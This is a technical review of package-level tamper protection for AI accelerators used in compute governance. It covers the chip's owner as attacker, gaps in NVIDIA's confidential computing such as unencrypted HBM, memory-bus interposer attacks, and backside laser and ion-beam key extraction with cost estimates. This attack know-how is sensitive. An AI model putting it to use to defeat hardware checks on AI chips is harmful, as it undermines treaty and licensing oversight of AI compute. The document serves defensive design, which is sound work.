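# Package-level tamper protection for AI accelerators with chiplets and on-package memory

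## AI accelerator packages and tamper boundaries

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Data centres receive it as a package, a single unit that an assembler solders to a circuit board. The package contains one or more compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), stacks of memory beside them, and the layers of wiring that join the two. The trade journalist LaPedus, in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*, describes a package as a small, rugged enclosure that improves a chip's performance and protects it from harsh operating conditions, but protecting the chip from its owner is a different task.

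A tamper boundary is a closed surface inside which a device prevents, detects or responds to physical interference. Makers of cryptographic coprocessors, which are small sealed computers that hold secret keys, have used such boundaries for decades. Researchers who want AI chips to report or limit their own use now need one for accelerators, because a chip's owner may not want it to do either. The package is an obvious candidate because it is the smallest unit that holds both the compute dies and their main memory. How well it could work as a tamper boundary depends first on how it is built.

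### One package from bottom to top

NVIDIA's Rubin, which the company presented in detail in January 2026, is a good example of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI accelerator. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, it contains two compute dies, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and separate chiplets, or companion dies, for the links to other processors. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC assembles these parts with a process named CoWoS-L. This is a weak source, but TSMC has published the structure of CoWoS-L packages, and Rubin's layers probably follow it closely.

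A grid of solder balls on the underside joins the package to the circuit board and carries power and data. The balls sit on the substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the silicon's fine connections out to the circuit board's coarser ones. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) explains that substrate wiring is too coarse for the traffic between a compute die and its memory. Manufacturers therefore add a layer of much denser wiring.

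In the simplest version, which *ATMPlace* (2025) uses as its model for simulating heat and bending, that layer is an interposer, a slab of silicon without transistors that rests on solder bumps and has vertical conductors called through-silicon vias running through it. Very large slabs are hard to make without defects. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* describes TSMC's solution, CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into a sheet of moulding compound. The sheet has a wiring layer on each face, and conductors run straight through the compound to bring power and signals up from the substrate. The paper's test package carried three logic dies and eight HBM stacks over more than ten bridges. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page dates volume production of CoWoS-L to 2024 and lists another version whose interposer is polymer and copper. Intel's equivalent, EMIB,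 buries the bridges in the substrate. The choice of design determines where the wires between compute and memory run, and so which layers a defender has to guard.

Microbumps, 30 to 60 micrometres apart in a typical CoWoS process, join the dies to the interposer. A resin called underfill fills the gaps around the solder joints, and moulding compound encloses the dies. The underfill is there to take some of the strain off the solder when the silicon and substrate heat up and expand by different amounts.

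Each HBM stack contains eight, twelve or more memory dies, connected vertically by through-silicon vias. NVIDIA lists twelve-die stacks for Rubin, with a total of up to 288 gigabytes of memory and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth. This memory traffic stays inside the package. Three kinds of data link lead out of the package, carrying up to 3,600 gigabytes per second to other GPUs, 1,800 to the adjacent central processor, and 256 to the host computer over PCIe.

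A metal lid closes the top of a typical package. Adhesive holds the lid to the substrate, and a thermal interface material fills the gap between the lid and the dies. *High Efficiency Polymer based Direct Multi-jet Impingement Cooling Solution* (2023) identifies this material as the major bottleneck in conventional cooling. The lid spreads heat and helps keep the package flat, and Rubin adds a stiffener to help with flatness. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described Rubin's lid as two pieces, plated with gold to resist corrosion by the liquid metal that carries heat from the lid to the cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. AI-Radar's *The Evolution of GPU Cooling* relays a DIGITIMES report that NVIDIA is moving away from a dual-piece cooling design, so the lid may have changed since then.

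Heat makes the top of the package the most contested surface. Rubin can draw 2,300 watts, against 1,000 to 1,400 for its predecessor Blackwell. Tom's Hardware, in a report on claims by the cooling company Frore, gives the governing relation as

$$T_j = T_{\text{inlet}} + Q \times R_{\text{total}}$$

where $T_j$ is the temperature of the silicon, $T_{\text{inlet}}$ that of the incoming coolant, $Q$ the power and $R_{\text{total}}$ the thermal resistance of everything in between. At 2,300 watts, a protective layer that added a hundredth of a degree per watt would make the die 23 °C hotter. Operators are tempted in the opposite direction, and some are considering GPUs with the lid removed.

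The orientation of the dies matters as much as the layers around them. A manufacturer builds transistors into one side of a silicon wafer, then adds many layers of metal wiring on top. In older packages, the wired side faced up, and thin wires ran from its edges down to the substrate. In a flip-chip package, the wired side faces down and rests on the interposer. Bumps across its whole area give thousands of power and data connections the shortest path. The other side, called the backside, is bare silicon. The lid or cold plate goes there because silicon conducts heat well and there are no bumps in the way. This arrangement also helps an attacker who removes the lid, because only silicon then covers the transistors, while the metal layers that might have screened them face the board.

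### Why governance proposals want a sealed boundary

The most developed proposal for sealing AI accelerators comes from a three-part series of April 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers two governments that might both want to limit some dangerous kind of AI development. Neither will hold back without assurance that the other is doing the same, and neither wants the other's inspectors reading its technical secrets. A neutral third party that both would trust is hard to find, so the series proposes using hardware in that role.

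Each AI chip would share an enclosure with a guarantee processor, an openly documented second processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure. It could also block workloads that break a rule.

Such a signature is only as trustworthy as the enclosure. An owner who could reach the guarantee processor might copy its signing key and sign false statements, or bypass the processor altogether. In the proposal, any attempt to open the enclosure therefore wipes the secrets in both chips. Designers can also choose to have the attempt blow many microscopic fuses, making the AI chip unusable.

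*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) leaves open how large the enclosure should be. It considers a single chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack and, as an extreme, a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop because they need less tailoring to a particular accelerator. But hardware fails, and for security nobody should open an enclosure once it is sealed. The paper cites the training run for Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days; confirmed hardware issues accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. With a boundary at the package, a technician could replace a failed unit without opening any seal. A breach would also expose one accelerator rather than the dozens in a rack.

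The small boundary also has drawbacks. Data that leaves it needs encryption. The manufacturer has to build in the protection, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated protective hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. The package also excludes the network interface controller, which links an accelerator to the data-centre network and is the component they think outsiders could most readily turn into a guarantee processor. They also suggest that a chip-scale enclosure, such as a sealed package, may need a larger one around it to keep tools at a distance.

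### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

The field uses its terms loosely. For example, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses "packaging" to mean a security enclosure around a device, while chip engineers use it to mean the assembly of dies and substrate. Four terms need to be distinguished, and the example of someone drilling through the lid of a package can illustrate them all.

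Tamper resistance makes drilling into the package harder, slower or more expensive, for example with a filler so tough that removing it tends to wreck the dies beneath. Tamper evidence is a lasting sign that inspectors can find later, such as a break in a surface pattern that nobody can restore. Tamper detection happens in the device during the attack. For example, when the drill cuts a conductor in a mesh, a circuit registers the change in electrical resistance. Tamper response is the automatic action that follows detection, such as erasing the device's keys.

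*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses slightly different categories. It calls a measure tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers, and tamper-proof if it stops all of them. It doesn't treat detection as a separate category, mentioning it only as the trigger for a response. For a package, the distinction between evidence and detection is worth keeping because the two have different practical requirements. Evidence can survive without electricity, but the owner must let an inspector in to examine it. Detection needs a working sensor and is useful only if it triggers a response or sends an alarm outside the building.

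One device can combine these functions. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that generates a secret key from its random electrical properties, a form of physical unclonable function (PUF). Drilling into the enclosure would corrupt the measurements used to generate the key, and without the key the device could no longer sign its reports. The damage would therefore provide evidence of tampering and part of the response, without a battery.

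None of this is ready-made for AI accelerators. Much of the existing research covers smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, adding tamper evidence and response to state-of-the-art accelerators at an acceptable price and scale is an unsolved problem.

### The owner as attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but when it is used for governance, the attacker may be the user. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that firms do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

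The attacker to design for is an owner who can keep the accelerator in a private laboratory for as long as the work takes. The owner can also practise on many identical units and ruin most of them. This weakens defences that rely on slowing the attack or on the package breaking during it. A team that destroys nine packages in ten while learning may still develop a reliable method. The owner can use the same instruments that semiconductor firms use to find faults in their own products, including scanning electron microscopes, which image a chip's structures, and focused ion beams, which remove or deposit material on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that both are getting cheaper. However, shrinking features, additional metal layers and advanced packaging make a particular security circuit harder to find and reach.

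Few real attackers will have all these advantages. CNAS classifies situations by how much the attacker will spend and how much the attacker minds being caught. In a minimally adversarial context, the attacker spends little and is very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, the attacker spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, the attacker no longer cares about discovery. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) instead classifies attackers by identity, as commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups or nation states.

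Petrie and Aarne expect a company under domestic regulation to act covertly, using a few trusted employees and a handful of devices that it could plausibly report as lost. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as a precedent. A state that secretly violates a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists but would still have to hide them. A state that openly abandons the treaty could assign thousands of experts and repeat a successful modification across its whole stock of accelerators.

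Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That seems right for verifying a treaty that both sides still observe. But evidence of tampering is of little use against an owner who has stopped admitting inspectors or who smuggled the chips in the first place. Only a response that disables the accelerator would help in those cases. Even then, Petrie and Aarne ask only that circumvention cost more than it gains for most actors in most circumstances, and they think nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the cost per device.

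### Keys, rule logic and model weights

Three kinds of asset need protection, and the consequences of compromise differ for each. Device keys are the secrets an accelerator uses to prove its identity and sign reports about its state, a process called attestation. Anyone who copies the key can produce reports in that accelerator's name from any machine.

The logic that enforces or reports on rules includes the meters that count computation and the circuits that check for a valid licence. Much of this logic need not be secret, but it must not be altered. Ansari's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making alteration laborious by spreading thousands of independent security blocks across each accelerator, so that there is no single point of failure. Ansari estimates that 10,000 blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100. He also notes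 that the scheme is weak because every block is exposed on the chip, with no tamper-proof boundary. A sealed package could provide such a boundary around all the blocks.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are valuable to thieves whether or not any governance scheme exists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting advanced models from nation-state adversaries, asks buyers to require tamper protection, a root of trust (the hardware whose keys and checks the rest of a device's security depends on) and attestation in their accelerator purchase contracts, and says they must raise these demands before the chip design is final. Buyers' commercial interest in protecting weights may do more than any treaty to bring about sealed packages.

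Evading a licensing rule on a large scale could mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, whereas stealing a model may require breaking into only one. A tamper boundary that takes weeks of expert labour per unit to defeat could therefore be adequate for governance but inadequate for protecting weights.

### Five conditions for a package boundary

Given such an attacker and such assets, a tamper boundary at the package edge has to meet five conditions.

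1. Everything that needs protection lies inside. HBM does, which is the main attraction of the package. A guarantee processor in the network controller does not, and neither does any part of the rule-checking that runs elsewhere on the board.

2. The boundary blocks or senses every physical way in. The lid and the bare silicon under it are the obvious approach, but the substrate below and the moulded edges are also routes to the wiring between dies.

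3. Signals that cross the edge cannot defeat it. A working accelerator needs power, timing signals and data from outside, and the owner controls the supply of all of them. An attacker who can make the chip err or give up its secrets through these connections has no need to open anything.

4. The sensors stay quiet through years of normal use. A package heats, cools and bends with its workload, and it ages. If each accelerator gave one false alarm per century, a cluster of 16,000 would still produce about 160 a year, or one every two to three days. Where the response is permanent destruction, each of those alarms costs a working accelerator.

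5. The response works in time, also without power. It has to finish before the attacker can reach the keys or cut the circuit that erases them. The owner also chooses when the electricity is on, and can unplug a package, store it for a year and open it cold. The boundary then needs either an energy supply of its own or a secret that the act of breaking in destroys.

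## What current accelerators protect at the package edge

NVIDIA sells accelerators whose security boundary is the edge of the package. Their confidential computing feature lets a customer run a program on someone else's machine without the operator being able to read or alter it. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the host computer whose memory the central processor (CPU) encrypts. NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the H100, part of the Hopper generation that came before Blackwell.

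The arrangement resembles the governance problem in that the party under suspicion physically possesses the hardware. But the boundary is logical, consisting of access rules and encryption. It controls what software and cables can carry across the package edge, but offers little protection against somebody who cuts through that edge.

### The attacker NVIDIA has in mind

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks that the design covers, including software attacks, the reinstallation of old and vulnerable firmware, the replay of recorded data, and "basic physical attacks". Its example of a basic physical attack is an interposer on a bus, which here means a probe between two components that records or changes the traffic, not the wiring layer inside a package. Sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope.

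Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how the H100's protection works. Their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), calls opening the package highly impractical in real-world scenarios. The same team's 2026 conference paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, attributes this to dense wiring and protective layers, which make it likely that the attacker will destroy the silicon. That assumption is sensible for a cloud customer worried about a rogue technician, who may get one attempt at one machine. It is much weaker against an owner who can afford to ruin most of the units, and neither paper tests it.

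The boundary is fairly tight against the access it is designed to block. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues checked the registers by reading every address in the 16-megabyte window through which host software normally reaches them, about 4.2 million reads. Turning confidential mode on cut the share of reads returning a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 reads). NVIDIA publishes no specification for these registers, so outsiders can't tell whether the ones still readable are harmless.

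### Encryption over PCIe and NVLink

Traffic between the CPU and the GPU crosses the circuit board over PCIe, where anyone with a bus analyser, a common debugging instrument, can record it. The H100 and the confidential virtual machine therefore need a shared secret before any sensitive data moves. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, and firmware in the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both sides the same secret without sending it over the wire. They derive 44 working keys from that secret, with separate keys for different engines in the GPU and, in most cases, for each direction of traffic.

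To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places the encrypted data in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that the GPU can read. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region. Results travel back the same way.

The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It mixes a changing number, the initialization vector, into the encryption of each message, so identical messages look different on the bus. It also attaches a tag that only a holder of the key can compute, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. Each end keeps its own count of messages, so an old message sent again fails the same check.

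The H100 does not quite encrypt everything that enters or leaves the GPU, though Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all of it must be encrypted. Gu and colleagues found that commands to the GPU's control processor travel with most of their metadata in plain text. A hostile host could see which stage a command had reached, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers that track them. The time taken by large transfers also reveals something about their size. None of this exposes model weights, but a governance scheme that relied on such commands to count computation would have to fix these weaknesses.

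NVLink, the connection between GPUs, was a bigger exception. Eight Hopper GPUs can serve one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them is unencrypted for performance reasons, according to Gu and colleagues. The H100's highest-bandwidth external connection, at 900 gigabytes per second, is therefore open to anyone who can tap it. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink.

Blackwell hardware can also encrypt the PCIe link directly, using circuits at both ends, which would remove the extra copying through staging buffers. However, NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 590 still describe staging buffers as the only method on both generations, and Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption only in February 2026. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection that spans a whole rack, including the links between GPUs and CPUs.

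### Unencrypted memory inside the package

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. NVIDIA's engineers consider memory inside the package secure against common tools such as interposers. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU relies solely on access control to protect this memory, whereas a confidential CPU encrypts the data it stores outside its own package.

An attacker who reached the wiring between the compute die and the HBM would therefore find model weights, program code and user data in plain text. Gu and colleagues warn that keys protecting data in transit may also remain in GPU memory, which is one reason the GPU wipes its memory before it is passed to another customer. Someone who recovered those keys could decrypt recorded PCIe traffic from the same session without touching the package again.

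It is unclear whether newer accelerators encrypt HBM. NVIDIA promises that Rubin will secure data "at rest, in transit, and in use". This could cover memory encryption but doesn't have to, since NVIDIA makes much the same claim for Hopper. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the Rubin rack "encrypts every bus", but the buses it described link GPUs and CPUs to each other. AMD's July 2026 launch statement for its MI400 accelerators lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but does not mention encrypted HBM (AMD, 2026). Neither company appears to have stated publicly that its current accelerators encrypt HBM, so a defender should probably assume they don't.

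### Attacks on memory outside the package

Ordinary server memory comes in modules that plug into the circuit board, so an attacker can reach its wiring without cutting anything. In 2025, three attacks exploited this access by placing an interposer between the CPU and a memory module. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on its successor, DDR5.

All three exploited weaknesses in how CPUs encrypt memory. Unlike the encryption of the GPU's PCIe traffic, the memory encryption in these systems did not mix in a changing number, so the same data written to the same address always produced the same ciphertext. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secrets by watching for repeated ciphertext. Battering RAM tampered with memory addresses so that the processor accepted ciphertext it should have rejected.

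In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that researchers had broken the confidentiality of encrypted data on running servers. It planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. This leaves a gap in NVIDIA's scheme. Nertney and Mandakolathur name protection against interposers on DDR memory as a goal, but they leave host memory encryption to the CPU vendors, and at least one of them, AMD, excludes the attack.

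None of the three attacks opened a GPU or read HBM, but they affect GPUs indirectly. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU receives it and has the authority to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. TEE.fail reports a practical case in which attestation keys stolen from a CPU let the researchers defeat the checks in NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without protection.

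By this comparison, memory is better protected inside the package. HBM has no socket where an attacker could insert a probe, and its connections are far finer than those of a memory module. But that protection depends entirely on how hard the connections are to reach. An attacker who probes DDR memory at least gets ciphertext, though the encryption is flawed, while the wires to the HBM (which a later section examines) carry unencrypted data.

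### What encrypting HBM would cost

Petrie and Aarne provide a rough way to judge whether HBM encryption is affordable. They count the operations that AES-GCM needs for each byte and compare the total with the arithmetic an H100 can do. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Computing the authentication tag takes about half as much again, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit integers. For a connection that carries $B$ bytes per second, the fraction is

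$$f = \frac{75 \times B}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

| Connection | Bandwidth on an H100 | Operations per second to encrypt it | Share of the H100's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | $9.6 \times 10^{12}$ | about 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | $6.75 \times 10^{13}$ | about 3% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | $2.25 \times 10^{14}$ | about 11% |

Petrie and Aarne's PCIe formula mistakenly repeats the HBM bandwidth, but their result of 0.5% is correct for the PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second. They offer their fractions as order-of-magnitude estimates of the computing power, energy or board space that encryption would take.

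The figures could be too high because AES consists mostly of substitutions and bitwise operations, which dedicated circuits do far more efficiently than the multipliers that produce the H100's headline number. Such circuits are already common in solid-state drives and network cards, although at lower speeds.

The 11% estimate probably also understates the overhead for memory, because it includes the arithmetic for authentication but not the space and bandwidth for the tags. If every 64 bytes of data carried a 16-byte tag, memory traffic would rise by a quarter. That would slow text generation, which NVIDIA describes as fundamentally limited by the memory subsystem. The memory controller would also need a trustworthy record of the latest version of each block. Without one, an attacker could put back an old block with its old tag, and the check would pass.

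The estimate also leaves out delay. On a link, the circuit can run AES before the data arrives, because this step depends only on the key and the message count. Combining the output with the data then adds almost no delay. Memory is harder to prepare for, because the processor may access any address next and the circuit can't run AES for a block until it knows which count was used to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne note that encryption has to be faster and add less delay the closer it is to the compute die.

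The estimate also covers only one end of a link. On a PCIe link, the CPU at the other end has to encrypt and decrypt too. In the first H100 systems with confidential computing, the CPU's encryption speed limited transfers to about 4 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of the link's capacity. HBM would avoid this bottleneck if the compute die did all the encryption and decryption and the memory only stored ciphertext.

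Encrypting memory is harder on newer hardware. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting Rubin's 22 terabytes per second of HBM traffic would take $1.65 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, or 83% of an H100's total throughput. Rubin has much more arithmetic to spare, but NVIDIA's headline figure for it is in a 4-bit format that isn't directly comparable. The ratio of HBM to NVLink bandwidth is more informative. It rose from about 3.3 on the H100 to about 6.1 on Rubin, so encrypting memory now takes more computation relative to encrypting the links.

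Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a pseudo-random sample of the traffic when there isn't enough capacity to check all of it. Sampling would probably detect an attacker who altered a lot of data, but it doesn't keep the data secret.

For now, a physical seal around the package seems a more natural way to protect HBM than encryption. Encryption would still be worth adding if its overhead fell, because a breach would then expose plaintext only on the compute die rather than anywhere in the package.

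### Secrets and functions on each side of the edge

The first condition for a package boundary was that everything needing protection lies inside. The H100 meets it only in part.

| Asset | Location | Side of the package edge |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Fuses in the compute die | Inside |
| Processors that check firmware, negotiate keys and sign reports | Compute die | Inside |
| Weights, code and data in use | HBM, in plain text | Inside |
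| Setting that turns confidential mode on | Memory chip attached to the GPU | Outside |
| External root-of-trust chip, where fitted | Circuit board | Outside |
| Firmware for the GPU's control processor | Host memory, supplied by the driver | Outside |
| The driver's copies of the session keys | Host memory | Outside |
| Weights before loading | Host memory, encrypted by the CPU | Outside |

The firmware can safely stay outside the package because it does not need to be secret and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. The circuit that does the checking has to be inside, together with the public key or fingerprint it checks against.

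An owner can switch confidential mode off, and the attestation report will show it. That is enough for a cloud customer, who can then refuse to send data, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to train a forbidden model and doesn't need anyone's approval. Enforcing a rule against the owner requires logic inside the package that no outside setting can disable.

The most serious mismatch concerns the session keys. Confidential computing assumes that one party runs the virtual machine and another holds the hardware. Under a treaty or licensing rule, the same party may well do both. The hardware's owner can then read the keys from the virtual machine, so encrypting PCIe traffic hides nothing from the party that the treaty or rule is meant to constrain.

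Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having the guarantee processors generate the keys. Each one creates a random key for its outgoing traffic, encrypts it with the public keys of the accelerators approved to receive that traffic, and sends them the encrypted key. If the guarantee processor and its encryption circuits are inside the package, the host handles only ciphertext. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to have a secure source of random numbers and a reliable clock, because otherwise an owner might predict its keys or get around a time limit. In a package-level design, both would have to move inside the package too.

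Their scheme uses one key per sender, shared by all of its receivers, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who breaks into one package would therefore get the keys of every accelerator that sends data to it, and could read those accelerators' traffic or forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a summary of what they have sent, using a private key that never leaves the device. This would expose forged messages, but the attacker could still read the traffic.

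## Attacks through the back of the compute die

An owner who wants to extract keys or plaintext from a package has to reach the silicon, and the shortest route is through the lid and the back of the compute die. Amini (2021) calls optical attacks through the back of the die the most successful attacks on secure chips in recent years.

### Why the back is exposed

Silicon blocks visible light but transmits near-infrared light with wavelengths above about 1 micrometre. An infrared microscope can therefore image the transistors through the back of a flip-chip die, where no wiring is in the way.

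The instruments used in these attacks were developed by chipmakers to find defects. As metal layers multiplied, engineers could no longer see in from the front, so they began looking through the back. According to *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020), failure-analysis laboratories usually have one machine for all the main optical methods, a laser scanning microscope with an infrared camera. Renting one costs about $300 an hour, including an operator.

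Logical partitions inside the chip don't stop attacks through the back of the die. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) points out that these partitions isolate a secure zone from its neighbours on the same die, but an attacker who comes in perpendicular to the die never crosses the boundaries between them.

A metal lid blocks light, ion beams and needles, so an attacker who wants to use any of them has to remove it first. *ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking* (2020) says the lid comes off easily, and *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) says the same of the heat sink. Both papers predate lids coupled to their cold plates with liquid metal, but a practised owner could probably remove those too. On a lidless package, the attacker can skip this step.

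### Reading a chip with light

Photon emission analysis is the most passive method. Transistors occasionally emit infrared photons when they switch, and a cooled camera can collect enough of them to show which parts of a chip are active. These photons are so rare that the chip has to repeat the same operation many times. The method is therefore good for locating a circuit but poor for reading a value that appears only once.

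Laser voltage probing measures the light reflected from a transistor, which varies slightly with the voltage there. An attacker can hold the laser on one spot to record a signal over time, or scan it to map the transistors that switch at a chosen frequency. This method also depends on repetition. Krachenfels and colleagues cite earlier work that used optical probing to extract the configuration data of an FPGA, a chip whose logic customers configure themselves.

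Laser logic-state imaging removes that limit. The attacker stops the chip's clock so the stored bits don't change, then makes the supply voltage ripple slightly. Only transistors that are switched on pass the ripple into the reflected light, so one scan shows the state of every register in view.

This undermines masking, the standard protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Masking splits each secret bit $x$ into $d+1$ shares that look random on their own and give the secret only when combined by exclusive-or:

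$$x = x_0 \oplus x_1 \oplus \dots \oplus x_d$$

The security proof for masking assumes that the attacker can observe at most $d$ points at once. Power analysis gets exponentially harder as the number of shares grows, but an image captures all the shares at once. In one of Krachenfels and colleagues' experiments, the three shares of a key's first byte were A6, 28 and 39 in hexadecimal, which combine to B7, the true value. They recovered full AES keys from masked designs on an FPGA. They estimate a rental cost of about $325 for a three-share key whose location is known and $7,200 for a two-share design with an unknown layout.

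A secure chip can make its clock hard to stop by generating it internally, and can erase its keys if the clock does stop. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) got around these defenses on AMD FPGAs by dropping the supply voltage so quickly that the logic froze while the registers kept their contents. The voltage sensor missed the drop. Two clock sensors detected that the clock had stopped, but the voltage was by then too low for the circuit that should have overwritten the secret. The researchers then read the secret bits by logic-state imaging. They also read secrets by measuring the chip's electrical impedance through its power connections. This second method doesn't require removing the lid and is covered later with the electrical attacks.

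Some secrets don't require freezing. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that a key that unlocks a circuit has to be present for as long as the circuit runs. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) used a related method, local heating with a laser, to read a key from battery-backed memory. This is a problem for tamper response because keys that a device should erase when someone breaks in are traditionally stored in battery-backed memory.

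Inspectors can use the same instruments. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) applies logic-state imaging to detect tampering with the logic configured on an FPGA. A treaty inspector could in principle check a sample of accelerators this way, but would also have to remove their lids.

### Changing a chip with lasers and ion beams

Laser light of a suitable wavelength frees electric charges in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a stored bit. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault injection, a laser can disturb a small chosen area, whereas voltage and clock faults often affect a whole system. Cheap equipment gives much cruder control. The first laser fault experiments used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, and produced random faults.

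*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) used photon emission to find the region that controls debugging on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Laser pulses there set bits that reopened debug access to the chip's secure side, even when the chip's software locks on those bits were active. The researchers could not set the corresponding bits for the first of the two processor cores and did not determine why, but access through the second core was enough. This attack is more worrying for governance than another stolen key because it changed what the chip would permit.

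An attacker can cause errors without light once the back of the die is exposed. Nagata and Miki describe an experiment in which voltage pulses from a needle touching the silicon caused errors in an encryption circuit. Comparing correct with faulty outputs revealed all 16 bytes of the key. Magnetic pulses from a coil caused errors over a much wider area, which makes them less useful for this kind of analysis.

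A focused ion beam can rewire a circuit permanently or open a hole through which a probe can reach a signal. The hole can be only a few times deeper than it is wide, so an attacker has to thin the silicon first to keep the hole from being so wide that it destroys too much of the circuit. In *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures*, Covic, Shi and colleagues model such holes as truncated cones, with depth-to-width ratios from 3 to 10, at three recent process nodes (manufacturing generations, each named after a length in nanometres).

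| Method | Published target | Process node | Result | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon emission | Flip-chip FPGA | 28 nm | Activity of a test circuit | Microscope with cooled infrared camera |
| Laser voltage probing | FPGA | 28 nm | Configuration data | Laser scanning microscope |
| Logic-state imaging | FPGA | 60 nm | Masked AES keys | The same, with control of clock and supply |
| Logic-state imaging | Flip-chip FPGA | 28 nm | Bits in frozen registers | The same, with control of supply |
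| Laser faults | 8-bit microcontroller | 350 nm | Single-bit or single-byte errors | Pulsed laser and microscope |
| Laser faults | RP2350 microcontroller | 40 nm | Secure debug access | Pulsed laser and microscope, with infrared camera |
| Ion-beam probing | Mathematical model | 14, 10 and 7 nm | Estimate of exposure | Focused ion beam workstation |

### From test chips to accelerators

Every experiment in the table used a process at least four generations older than the 5-nanometre class. None used a data-centre accelerator, and there seems to be no public demonstration of a backside attack on one. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues find in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that security research on AI hardware has concentrated on GPUs and that newer architectures have not been fully evaluated. The lack of published attacks is weak evidence of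 safety, because chipmakers routinely use these instruments on their own advanced products and have little reason to publish ways to attack them.

The usual reason for optimism about resisting optical attacks is their limited resolution. Krachenfels and colleagues worked with a resolution of about 1 micrometre. A lens placed in contact with the silicon improves this to about 200 nanometres, which is still far larger than a modern transistor. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that at the 7-nanometre node and below, optical tools can hardly distinguish individual gates even with such a lens.

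An attacker can read a stored bit without distinguishing individual gates, as long as the whole register looks different when it holds a one. Krachenfels and colleagues read one register from a patch about 7 by 9 micrometres on a 60-nanometre chip. If that patch shrank in proportion to the node names, it would be about 0.66 micrometres across at 5 nanometres, or roughly three times the width of the best optical spot. Real circuits have shrunk less than the names suggest, which helps the attacker. A very good laboratory could therefore probably still read registers in a 5-nanometre accelerator, though with less margin. Precise laser faults look harder, because a spot 1 micrometre wide would hit several registers at once.

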